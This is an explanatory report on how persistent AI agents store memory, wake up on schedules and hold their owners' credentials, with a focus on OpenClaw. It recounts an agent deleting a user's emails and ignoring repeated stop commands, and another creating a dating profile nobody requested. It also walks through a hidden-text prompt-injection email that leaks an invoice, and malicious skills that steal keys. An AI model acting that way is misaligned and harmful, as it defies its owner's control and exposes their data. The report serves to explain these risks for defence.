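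MemGPT's clearest success was on a task that required a chain of lookups. The researchers gave the models 140 pairs of long random codes, each made up of a key and a value, in 30 different arrangements. Looking up a key could return a value that was itself a key and also had to be looked up, up to four times. GPT-3.5 failed every case with even one extra lookup, and GPT-4 failed every case with three in the later version of the paper. MemGPT with GPT-4 succeeded at every chain length because it did one lookup at a time. It was also explicitly instructed to continue until the result was no longer a key. MemGPT with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, began to fail at two extra lookups.

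The design needed a model that called functions reliably. GPT-3.5 often called them incorrectly, and popular versions of the open model Llama 2 called functions that didn't exist.

### What Letta changed

Letta (2024) was presented as an alternative to stateless calls. Its server kept each agent's memory and messages in a database and built prompts from them. A developer could replace the underlying model and keep the memory, although a new model may interpret the same notes differently.

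The working context became a set of memory blocks. Each block has a label, some text, a size limit and, optionally, a description of how to use it. A typical agent has a "human" block about the user and a "persona" block about itself. If the agent says that it likes vanilla ice cream, for example, it can write this in the persona block and give the same answer next time. Developers can edit any block directly or make it read-only for the agent. Making blocks read-only comes close to DeChant's condition that agents should not edit their own memories, but by default agents can edit their blocks. Several agents can also share a block, as Letta explains in its guide to the feature, so a correction or mistake by one agent reaches all of them.

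Letta has since dropped parts of MemGPT's design. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were trained to make several tool calls in a row and stop when they were done, so Letta removed the heartbeat flag from its newer design. In early 2026 it also replaced its special memory functions with ordinary files, which agents edit with the same tools they use for programming.

According to *MemFS*, Letta's guide to its current system, the harness puts the files in an agent's top-level memory folder into every prompt. An index lists the other folders, and the agent opens their files when it needs them. This keeps MemGPT's division between a small amount of text that is always in the prompt and a larger amount that the model has to look for. The program git records each change to the files, so an owner who notices a false statement can see when it first appeared and restore the earlier text.

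### Processing between conversations

An agent's memory can also change while nobody is talking to it. In Letta's first version of this feature, a second agent shared the main agent's memory and edited it in the background. In the current version, which Letta calls "dreaming", a background agent reviews recent conversations, for instance after a set number of messages, and saves what seems useful. Anthropic offers a similar process under the same name, announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

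The research behind Letta's feature was more about reasoning than memory. A model usually receives background material *c* and a question *q* together, and it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning while the user waits. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model read *c* in advance and rewrite it as *c*′, including conclusions that might be useful. When the question arrived, the model answered from *c*′ and *q* with much less reasoning.

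One of their problems shows how this can help. The background material describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Before any question arrives, a model can work out that the first player loses if the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. When the model is then asked how many stack sizes up to 2,024 guarantee a win for Bob, it only has to count them, which gives 809.

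Lin and colleagues split two collections of mathematics problems in this way and tested models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy. More work in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on one collection and 18% on the other. With ten questions about the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting.

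The gains were smaller when the questions were hard to predict from the material. When a model could reason at length after receiving the question, preparing in advance sometimes made its answers slightly worse, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. In a programming test, the saving was at most a factor of about 1.5, and the test checked only whether the agent changed the right files, not whether its code worked. Several of the researchers, including Lin, worked at Letta. Their results are evidence that preparation can save time, but the researchers didn't measure whether background processing makes an agent's memory of a person more accurate.

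### Longer windows, searchable stores and plain files

The simplest alternative to a memory system is a longer window. GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens would barely hold the four months of conversation in the Six Flags example. This avoids losing information in storage, but the harness has to send the whole history with every question. Memori Labs, which sells a memory product, measured an average of 26,031 tokens per question for full histories on one benchmark, against 1,294 for its own product. Models also make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt than of information near either end, according to research cited in *Always-On Agents*. *Always-On Agents* notes that a memory system has the same problem if it fills the window with search results.

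Another approach is to cut the history into passages, store an embedding of each one in a database called a vector store, and retrieve the passages closest to the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, RAG keeps the original wording and doesn't need a language model to save the passages.

Mem0, a commercial memory product with an open-source version, uses a language model to select what it stores. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), which compares Mem0 with long context windows, describes the process. The system divides a conversation into chronological segments, and a model reduces each segment to short, separate facts. To answer a question, the system finds the facts closest to it and gives them to a second model. This saves space, but the search can't find a detail that the first model left out. Other products store facts as a graph that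 links people and things by their relations.

The remaining option is to keep notes in plain text files. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example. OpenClaw works in a similar way, as the next section describes. An owner can read and correct these files without special software. Whether the agent finds the right note depends on how well it has named and organised the files.

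### What the benchmarks show

Many comparisons of memory systems use LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, AI-generated conversations between two fictional speakers. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (August 2025) reported that an agent with the conversations in a file scored 74.0%, while Mem0 had reported 68.5% for its best version. Both used GPT-4o mini. Letta concluded that an agent's skill with a search tool mattered more than the type of store. Its agent could turn "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into a search for "Calvin motivation setbacks", and search again if that failed. But Letta's server had also made embeddings of the file, so this was not a test of plain files alone. Letta also said it could not work out how Mem0 had obtained an earlier score for MemGPT, and that Mem0 hadn't answered its questions.

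Plain retrieval does fairly well on the same benchmark. Logica Mind, a competing open-source library, reproduces scores from Mem0's paper in which the best retrieval baseline reached 61%, ahead of three of the five memory systems compared. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Naive RAG Is Stronger Than We Thought".

By 2026, Mem0 was reporting much higher scores for its own product, including 94.4% on LongMemEval, a test of a chat assistant's memory over many sessions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested Mem0 on the same benchmark with two smaller models and reported scores of 56.6% and 59.4%. Neither source is neutral, because the paper introduces a competing system called StateMem. The table gives the paper's results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of the two models.

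| System | Benchmark | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta agent with an uploaded file | LoCoMo | 74.0% | Letta, on its own product |
| Mem0, best version in 2025 | LoCoMo | 68.5% | Mem0, on its own product |
| Best plain retrieval | LoCoMo | 61% | Mem0, as a comparison for its product |
| Mem0 in 2026 | LongMemEval | 94.4% | Mem0, on its own product |
| Mem0 | LongMemEval | 59.4% | Researchers with a competing system |
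| StateMem | LongMemEval | 65.6% | The same researchers, on their own system |
| Full history in the prompt | LongMemEval | 66.6% | The same researchers, as a comparison |

The two LongMemEval scores for Mem0 differ by 35 points, but both could be right because the model that answers the questions, the version of the product and the grading can all change a score. An advertised percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a product will perform with another model. Scores from a single test are easier to compare. In the DeepSeek test, no memory system beat sending the full history, and even with the full history the model got a third of the questions wrong.

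A better experiment would vary the model that writes the memory separately from the model that reads it. *Memory Tax* (2026) does this with three models, using each one in both roles. Its comparisons include a very crude search for passages containing the two rarest words in the question. An elaborate memory system has to beat that search to justify its extra processing.

LoCoMo's histories, at about 26,000 tokens, are also too short to show when a memory system becomes necessary. BEAM is a more demanding benchmark, with versions of about one million and ten million tokens. Mem0 reports 64.1% on the shorter version and 48.6% on the longer one. Mem0 has an incentive to report high scores for its own product, so the drop is probably real.

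These tests mostly measure whether a system can find information in a history that someone else supplied. *Always-On Agents* argues that a persistent agent also has to choose what to save, when to rely on it, and when to change or remove it. Mem0 also acknowledges that most benchmarks test retrieval far more thoroughly than saving and forgetting. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will manage its own memory well for a year.

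### Failures without an attacker

An agent may never save a fact, or may save it where it has no effect. When an agent is "not consistently remembering important information", Letta advises the owner to tell it to be more diligent and explain what it should store. This may help, but it depends on the same model following the new instruction. An agent that hasn't saved a fact is in about the same position as a stateless assistant, except that the owner may assume it knows the fact.

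Stale facts can be worse than having no memory. In another of MemGPT's examples, the user says that they and James have broken up, and the model changes "Boyfriend named James" to "Ex-boyfriend named James" in the working context. If it had missed the news, the old line would have appeared in every later prompt. After the correction, recall storage still holds months of messages from when the couple were together, and a search for James may return those first. The messages have dates, but the model has to take them into account. The StateMem paper presents a separate test of such changes, with 322 questions about conversations of roughly 165 or 600 turns. Its system beat the strongest competing memory system with both models, which suggests that methods designed to find old statements can be worse at identifying which statement is current.

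Recursive summaries lose detail each time the window fills up. A minor fact with a hypothetical 80% chance of surviving each new summary would have only a 33% chance of surviving five (0.8⁵). Packer and colleagues observed the effect in GPT-4, whose score rose from 63.0% to 79.2% when they replaced the summary of the last session with its full text. GPT-3.5 did not improve, possibly because it made poor use of the extra text. MemGPT keeps the original messages so that the model can search them, but the model must first detect that the summary is missing something.

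Background processing can introduce errors. Letta writes that memories "inevitably become less organized" over long use, and it provides a tool that splits large files, merges duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 files. Each merge could wrongly combine two separate facts. In the sleep-time experiments, the background agent had instructions to draw "potential hypotheses" from its memories and, if uncertain, to replace old facts with the most likely new ones. A later calculation can expose a wrong guess in a mathematics problem, but the agent may have no way to check a guess about a person, such as why they stopped mentioning James. In later sessions, it will read that guess as part of what it knows about them.

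## How always-on agents wake up and carry state between runs

A memory file has no effect until a program puts it into a prompt. In OpenClaw that program is the gateway, an ordinary process that the owner leaves running on a laptop, a Mac mini or a rented server. It connects the model with its tools and with messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage. According to OpenClaw, the scheduler also runs in the gateway, so scheduled jobs don't run while the gateway is off. The gateway keeps its list of jobs in a database, so the list survives a restart.

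For most of the day the gateway only waits, and no model is running.

### One day

Suppose a translator keeps OpenClaw running on a Mac mini at home, set up as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described in October 2026. At 8:00 the gateway sends the model a heartbeat prompt, as it does every 30 minutes by default. The model is instructed to follow a short checklist, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to answer NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. The model answers NO_REPLY and the gateway drops the answer, so the translator sees nothing.

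At 9:00 a scheduled job starts, because the translator once asked the agent to summarize new email every weekday morning. A scheduled job has its own instruction and start time, whereas on a heartbeat the model decides whether there is anything to do. The job can run in an existing conversation or in a new session with no history.

At 11:10 the translator sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to compare two long contracts. The gateway puts the request in a queue that allows one run per session, so two runs can't change the same conversation at once. The comparison is still running at 11:30, when the next heartbeat is due. The gateway records that heartbeat as skipped and tries again at 12:00.

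At 14:20 a client's email arrives and Gmail notifies the gateway, which starts a run. OpenClaw also accepts webhooks, which are messages that other programs send to a web address to report an event. A command the agent left running in the background can also start a run when it finishes. When an outside event like the client's email starts a run, someone other than the owner chooses its timing and supplies part of what the agent reads.

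Like Letta, OpenClaw reviews its notes overnight in a process called dreaming. It scores recent notes, partly by how often the agent has looked them up, and moves the ones that qualify into long-term memory. Dreaming is on by default.

An owner can turn off an agent's regular heartbeats by setting the interval to zero, but a finished background command can still wake the agent.

### What the model reads when it wakes

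OpenClaw calls its folder of text files the workspace. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and manner. USER.md contains the owner's preferences, written as instructions. MEMORY.md contains lasting facts and decisions, and a file for each day holds more detailed notes. HEARTBEAT.md was the checklist for heartbeats.

OpenClaw's harness loads MEMORY.md automatically at the start of a session, according to its *Memory overview* as it stood on 22 November 2026, though some descriptions say the model has to search for it. The harness also loads today's and yesterday's notes when the owner starts afresh with the command /new or /reset, but the model has to search for older notes. The overview doesn't give a version number, but the latest stable version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) on 11 November was 2026.11.3.

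The disagreement probably arose because the rule has exceptions that have changed over time. In early 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Memory*, MEMORY.md loaded only in the owner's main private session, so it didn't load in group chats. By April, according to OpenClaw's *Memory Overview*, it loaded at the start of every direct-message session. In the November version, the harness leaves the file out if the harness's records mark the contents as untrusted. If the file is too long, the harness puts a shortened copy in the prompt without changing the original. Owners could also set heartbeats to skip the workspace files, which saved money but meant that rules in MEMORY.md didn't apply to those runs.

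A smaller disagreement concerns when the harness reads MEMORY.md. *Memory System*, an outsider's reading of the source code by langcraft-flux, reports that the harness rereads the file on every turn, not only when a session starts. If that is right, a line the agent saves at 10:00 can affect the same conversation at 10:05.

Hermes Agent, the rival from Nous Research, also has files called MEMORY.md and USER.md, but it copies them into the prompt only at the start of each session. Anything saved during a session goes into the file but doesn't appear in the prompt until the next session. This keeps the beginning of the prompt the same, so the provider can keep charging the lower price for cached text. The delay keeps a newly saved mistake out of the current session's prompt, but it also means an owner who corrects the file has to start a new session before the prompt includes the correction.

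Hermes also turns completed tasks into skills, which are stored instructions for similar tasks. If it has worked out how to download the translator's bank statements, it can write down the steps and follow them next month. That should save time, but if the agent skipped a check to finish the task the first time, it may have written that shortcut into the skill.

Hermes and OpenClaw use the word "heartbeat" slightly differently. In Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the owner gives a conversation one recurring instruction, such as checking software every ten minutes, and the harness repeats it whenever the conversation is idle. Each scheduled job in Hermes, by contrast, starts a new session. OpenClaw's heartbeat began as a general check that ran even if the owner hadn't asked for anything specific.

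OpenClaw rebuilt its heartbeat during 2026. In April, its checklist was still kept in the file HEARTBEAT.md, but by October it had moved into the gateway's database. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat had become an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check" by 24 November. It still runs every 30 minutes by default, but OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. An owner who follows an older guide and writes a rule in that file may wrongly believe the agent is following it.

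In both the October and November designs, the agent can rewrite its own checklist during a run, so it can leave instructions for the next run without the owner seeing the change. This is useful when a task is waiting on somebody's reply. But if the agent wrongly notes that an invoice is unpaid, it will reread that note every half hour, up to 48 times a day.

### What a heartbeat costs

A heartbeat every 30 minutes triggers 48 runs a day, most of which may end in NO_REPLY. If each run sends 20,000 input tokens and input costs $4 per million tokens, the owner pays 48 × 20,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $3.84 a day, or about $115 a month, not counting output tokens or caching.

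The assumption of 20,000 tokens is low for an agent with a long history. By default, a heartbeat runs in the agent's main conversation and sends the entire history, which OpenClaw estimates at about 100,000 tokens. A heartbeat in a fresh session sends only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The table uses the same price throughout.

| Heartbeat setting | Runs a day | Input tokens per run | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
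| Worked example | 48 | 20,000 | $3.84 |
| Main conversation, every 30 minutes | 48 | 100,000 | $19.20 |
| Main conversation, every hour | 24 | 100,000 | $9.60 |
| Fresh session, every 30 minutes | 48 | 2,000–5,000 | $0.38–$0.96 |

OpenClaw defaults to the hourly interval when the owner connects to Anthropic's models with a login token instead of an API key. All four figures assume that the model answers without calling any tools. If it makes four tool calls first, the harness sends the prompt five times, and the cost is at least five times as high. Caching can reduce the bill, but only if the provider still has the prompt cached half an hour later.

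Owners therefore have a good reason to choose fresh sessions, but a fresh session doesn't include what they said in the main conversation. If the translator wrote "don't contact the Berlin client this week" on Monday and the agent didn't save it, a heartbeat that runs in a fresh session on Tuesday won't have that instruction.

Owners can also save money by using a cheaper model for heartbeats. In the October version, a heartbeat that switched the shared session to a small model could leave that model in place for the owner's next message. If the model had room for only 32,000 tokens, the conversation might no longer fit.

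### How compaction can delete a safety instruction

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, OpenClaw compacts the older messages, much as MemGPT did. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk and only the model's input changes.

An instruction such as "don't delete anything until I say so" is easy to lose when older messages are summarised. The owner usually gives it at the start, so it is among the oldest messages when the context window fills up. It is also short, and the summary may have to cover hundreds of pages of other material. A model could sum up the first hour as "the user wants help clearing out old email", which is accurate but omits the instruction. An agent may notice that it has lost a fact and search for it, but nothing would alert it to a missing prohibition, because it can carry out the task without one.

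A small test won't reveal the problem. Suppose each email is 100 tokens. A test inbox of 50 emails adds 5,000 tokens to the prompt, and the instruction stays in the context window throughout. An inbox of 3,000 emails adds 300,000 tokens, which would force at least one compaction in a 200,000-token context window.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described this happening to her. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to TechBriefly (2026), this worked for weeks on an unimportant test inbox. When she connected the agent to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

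The programmer Simon Willison reproduced one of Yue's screenshots on his blog. In it, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing. Over the next three minutes she tells it not to do that, then to stop, then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it keeps running commands. One has the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and another is meant to loop until everything old is gone. Yue said that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the compaction lost her original instruction.

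The screenshot is fairly good evidence that the agent kept working after Yue told it to stop, but the evidence for the cause is weaker. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out yet. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the public record doesn't establish her exact setup or independently confirm that compaction was the cause.

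Yue's own files could probably show whether her account is correct. According to the documentation for OpenClaw version 2026.2.13, from shortly before the incident, the software saved each compaction summary in the session's history (OpenClaw, 2026). A summary that left out her instruction would support her account, while one that included it would mean the model had the instruction and didn't follow it.

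The reported damage grew as people retold the story. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, cautiously wrote in the title of *Incident 1542* that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" Yue's emails. In early March, the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", according to Fortune (2026). Two hundred emails are unlikely to have been her entire inbox, which was too big for the agent to read.

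It also isn't clear why the stop messages failed. Either the four messages didn't reach the model in time, perhaps because they waited in the queue behind the run they were meant to stop, or the model didn't act on them. By November OpenClaw had code to detect stop commands, which Releasebot mentions because long strings of punctuation could stall it. The agent was clearing out email, and nothing in the screenshot suggests that it was trying to stay on, although ignoring four messages looks a little like what OpenAI feared in 2023, an agent that protects itself in order to finish its task.

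The case is weaker evidence about persistence than its fame suggests. A one-session agent with the same email tool and inbox would also have filled its context window and compacted the conversation, without a timer or any memory from an earlier session. Persistence may still have contributed in two ways. If the workspace files contained a leftover instruction, that would have been stored memory. The agent was also running on a machine in another room, which is normal for an always-on agent but makes it harder to reach in an emergency.

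OpenClaw partly guards against this kind of loss. Before compaction, the harness runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. In the November version, though, the agent can add text only to the daily note during that turn, and the harness doesn't put the daily note into every prompt. The agent could therefore save an instruction and later act without seeing it. MEMORY.md is a better place for an instruction, as long as the file is short enough that the harness doesn't cut the instruction from the prompt.

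A model may not follow a rule even if the rule stays in the prompt. OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and recommends approval settings and sandboxing, which restricts what the agent's programs can reach. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, she would have lost none of it, whatever the summary left out.

### Runaway loops

Like a one-session agent, an always-on agent can get stuck repeating itself within one run. Wake-ups also allow it to loop across runs. Suppose the agent starts a backup in the background, and the backup fails. The failure wakes the agent, which starts the backup again, and that fails too. Each run is short and looks sensible on its own, so a limit on steps per run would not stop the loop.

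In October, OpenClaw guarded against this by requiring at least 30 seconds between runs started by events that its heartbeat system handled. A second check delayed new runs after five had started within a minute. These limits slowed a loop but didn't end it, because the postponed work resumed after the wait. A loop that ran every 30 seconds would run 2,880 times a day. At the price and prompt size in the worked example, that would cost $230.40 a day, 60 times as much as the normal heartbeat.

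Time limits also vary by type of run. By default, an ordinary heartbeat can last at most ten minutes, while a run that continues work after a background command has finished gets the normal agent limit of 48 hours. Some legitimate jobs need that long, but an agent that goes wrong on a Friday evening could still be running on Sunday.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often such loops happen. The developers seem to have taken the problem seriously enough to add guards, but that doesn't show how many owners have had a surprise bill.

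### Whether owners review unattended runs

Yue found out what her agent was doing because she was watching it. No published study seems to measure how often owners check what their agents did during unattended runs, so the evidence comes mostly from how the software presents those runs.

By default, OpenClaw hides most heartbeat runs from the owner. The October version hid heartbeat prompts and "nothing to report" answers from the chat history, though the saved transcript could still include them. An agent could also act and mark the result as not worth a notification. The harness then gave the model that result as background when the owner next sent a message, but it kept only the latest such result for each session.

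Filtering out routine reports is sensible because an owner who spent one minute on each of 48 daily runs would spend 48 minutes a day supervising the assistant. The owner would also soon mute notifications that arrived every half hour with nothing to report. But the filter relies on the model's judgement of what the owner needs to know. If the model misclassifies an action as routine, the owner is unlikely to hear about it.

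Users can easily lose track of what an agent has done. One user, augmentedthinker, who publishes notes on running OpenClaw, had an agent that sent quotations over Telegram. The messages arrived but weren't in the active chat log. The heartbeats had run in separate sessions, and their prompts and tool calls were in files in another folder. The user concluded that the work was "fully auditable", which is true for someone who knows where to look. Here the user had visible messages to trace, but if an overnight run had changed a file and sent nothing, the owner would have had no reason to open that folder.

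The November redesign made reviewing easier in one respect, because each former heartbeat is now a job in a list with its own run history. But it also removed a check that, in October, made OpenClaw skip the regular heartbeat if it had no way to reach the owner. Since the migration, according to OpenClaw's guidance for owners, a missing route "no longer skips the run before execution", so the agent can do the work even when it has nowhere to send the report.

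## What happens when an agent holds its owner's credentials

An agent that works overnight needs standing credentials because its owner isn't awake to log in. If the translator with the Mac mini wants a summary of new email before breakfast, the gateway must already have access to the mailbox, and it keeps that access for the rest of the day. Several of OpenClaw's best-known security incidents in 2026 involved standing credentials, though in some of them the model's behavior was not at fault.

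### What the agent holds and where

The translator's agent needs an API key for the model, a login for WhatsApp and access to Gmail. Much of this access relies on tokens, strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. The gateway also has a token, which lets the owner control the agent from a browser. If the agent uses a browser in which the translator has logged in to a shop or a bank, it also has the cookies that keep those logins open. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies among the things OpenClaw needs to work as designed.

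OpenClaw keeps nearly all of this in one folder on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the WhatsApp login has its own file, the Telegram token may be in the main settings file, and the model logins are in a database. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the disk and making the folder readable only by the owner's account. The folder also holds transcripts of past sessions, which may include a password the owner pasted into the chat.

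In the first half of 2026, many of these keys were stored in plain text. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated this a critical threat because anyone who could read the files containing the keys could take over the owner's accounts. Owners could replace a key in the settings with a reference to a password manager, but had to do this for each key. *Securing OpenClaw with 1Password*, by an owner called mprokopov, describes running the software on a home server for a few weeks before using its audit command, which found five keys in plain text. The owner had known about them but hadn't got around to moving them.

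Plain-text keys are a bigger problem for an agent than for most programs because the agent has tools for reading files. OpenClaw warned that an agent could get around key masking by opening a file that still contained the key. A web page with a hidden instruction to print the settings file might then be enough to make the agent output the key.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes misuse credentials without stealing them. In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to its company's billing file. A user without that permission specified the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

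Suppose a stranger emails the translator to ask for a quotation. The email also asks, in white text on a white background, for the latest invoice to the Berlin client as a sample. Gmail notifies the gateway, which starts a run and puts the email into the prompt. The model treats the hidden request as part of its task and calls the search tool. The harness connects to Gmail with the translator's token, and Gmail returns the invoice because the token is valid. The model then attaches the invoice to its reply, so the stranger receives it without ever having had the translator's password or the right to read the translator's mail.

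Hardy's compiler could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. A similar check is harder for the harness because the prompt mixes the owner's instructions with the stranger's email. When the model calls the search tool, the harness receives a request from the translator's agent and can't trace it to the sentence that led to it.

OpenClaw controls who can message an agent. In most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message. This check doesn't cover the stranger's email in the example, because the agent reads it as part of its work.

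If the agent couldn't look up private information in its owner's account and send it to somebody else, it would lose much of its appeal. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 describes an owner whose brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner tells the agent to find the answer, and it searches the owner's email for the receipt and replies to the brother. The attack involves the same steps, but the request comes from someone other than the owner.

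A one-session agent with the same email tools could make this mistake too, but when an agent has standing credentials and a trigger, the stranger doesn't have to wait for the translator to open a session. The next section covers what happens if the agent also saves the hidden sentence in its memory.

### Approval, expiring tokens and standing access

An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent less access. The table applies three arrangements to the stranger's email.

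| Access | Work overnight | What the stranger's email could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner approves each action once | The agent waits for an answer | Nothing, unless the owner approves the reply | Owners may stop reading the requests |
| A narrow token, such as permission to read one mail folder for a day | The agent can work within that limit | The agent might reveal mail from that folder, if it has some other way to send it | Somebody has to choose the limit and renew the token |
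| Full standing access | The agent can do anything the owner can | The agent might search and send anything in the mailbox | A theft or mistake affects the whole account until the owner withdraws access |

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single trusted owner can by default run commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. The project calls this an intentional choice for ease of use. Turning approvals on gives the owner some protection, but OpenClaw does not promise to check everything that an approved command loads, so a harmless-looking script could still load a hostile file.

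According to TechSpot, version 2.0 lets an owner approve a recurring job once, and the approval expires if the job's behaviour changes. The translator could approve the morning email summary once and let it run while asleep. This rule may not catch an email that misleads the model while the job's instructions stay the same.

Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that the remedy is delegated access, not encryption. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has an interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound. Encrypting a key makes it harder to steal, while a limited token restricts what anyone holding it can do, including the agent. With OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, a service can let a program read mail but not send it.

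Expiring access tokens offer limited protection because an agent that runs for months also needs a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. OpenClaw stores both kinds for some of the outside tools it connects to. A thief who copies only the access token may be able to use it for just an hour, but one who copies the whole folder also gets the refresh token and can keep renewing access until the owner or the service revokes it.

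### Flaws in the software around the model

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the Control UI, the web page from which an owner runs the gateway, and did not involve how a model reads text. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address automatically and sent the stored gateway token. An attacker could put the address of their own server in a link, and an owner who clicked on it would send the attacker the token.

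With the token, the attacker could connect to the owner's gateway, turn off its safety controls and run any command. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, gateways that accepted connections only from the owner's machine were vulnerable too, because the owner's browser made the first connection from that machine. CyberInsider credits the discovery to Mav Levin of the security company DepthFirst, who combined two logic flaws into a working attack.

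Steinberger's team released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News (2026). MITRE published the official entry, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), on 1 February, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

Every installation older than the fix was exposed, but there is little sign that anyone used the flaw in an attack. In an assessment added to the flaw's entry on 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible damage as total but listed exploitation only as a proof of concept, meaning that somebody had shown the attack could work. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that the flaw is not on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. This evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a bank's software, because a person running an agent on a home computer may never notice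 or report a stolen token.

In OpenClaw, this mistake gave a stranger access to whatever the gateway could reach. The owner's standing credentials made an ordinary web flaw much more serious than it would have been in a program that only controlled a thermostat. GitLab's advisory database describes a similar case in the Mac app, which put the gateway's token and password into a web address when it opened the Control UI. The browser then stored the token where scripts on the page could read it. Version 2026.3.7 fixed this.

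Some owners made their gateways reachable from the open internet, where a stranger could find them with a simple scan. CyberInsider reports that the number of OpenClaw instances rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January. Li and colleagues' figure of about 500,000 reachable instances in late March suggests that the number kept growing. A gateway that answers a scan may still require a token before it does anything. Nobody seems to have published a count of break-ins through exposed gateways.

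According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a gateway on an ordinary computer now accepts connections only from that computer by default. Owners often choose to run it in a container (a closed-off environment for running a program) for safety, but OpenClaw's ready-made container images make the gateway reachable from outside unless the owner changes the setting.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January, and many OpenClaw owners let their agents join. On 1 February, 404 Media reported that an exposed database on Moltbook's servers let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The database held the keys that agents used to identify themselves to Moltbook, so an outsider with a key could post as somebody else's agent.

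A Moltbook key doesn't give access to the owner's email. The indirect risk was probably greater, since other agents read the posts, and an outsider could have used a hijacked account to send them hostile instructions. The open database meant that an outsider could have taken over every account, but no reliable count of actual takeovers seems to exist. Leaving a database open is an old mistake in web software and doesn't require a bad decision by a model.

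### Malicious skills

Attackers can also get owners to install malicious skills, which are stored instructions, often with program code, for tasks such as checking the weather or trading cryptocurrency. Anyone could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Li and colleagues report that Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills in early 2026 and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Auth0 writes that the number had passed 800 by February, roughly a fifth of the marketplace. Later reports put the total at 1,184.

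The marketplace was growing (if 800 skills made up 20% of it, it held about 4,000), and the investigation widened to cover more of it, so these figures don't show that the danger tripled.

Researchers named the campaign ClawHavoc. According to Auth0, its main target was a plain-text file in OpenClaw's folder that contained keys and that every skill could read. A weather skill could therefore copy the key for an owner's model account, even though it didn't need it.

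The totals count malicious skills, so they don't measure how many people were affected. One popular skill could have stolen keys from thousands of people, while a skill that nobody installed stole none. Auth0 says that ClawHavoc "proved what happens next" when every skill reads the same file. The campaign proves that attackers wanted the keys and had a way to get them, but it doesn't show how many they took.

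*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills contained at least one vulnerability, a weakness that somebody else could exploit. An honest author can leave one by accident, so this figure measures something different from Koi's 12%, and the two can't meaningfully be added.

Some malicious skills work like any other malware. If a skill includes a program that copies the key file to a server, the model's judgement hardly matters after installation. Others contain only text, such as an instruction to run a certain command before the agent starts. These work only if the model follows the instruction, and a more careful model might refuse.

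OpenClaw has since put more work into moderation. In a spring 2026 post, it reports closing more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. These figures don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

### When the model chooses how to use the keys

In February 2026 a computer science student named Jack Luo found that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. The profile was on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents make profiles and talk to one another on behalf of people. Luo had set the agent up to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. According to press reports of 14 February, he had not explicitly told it to create the profile, and he said that the profile did not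 represent him authentically.

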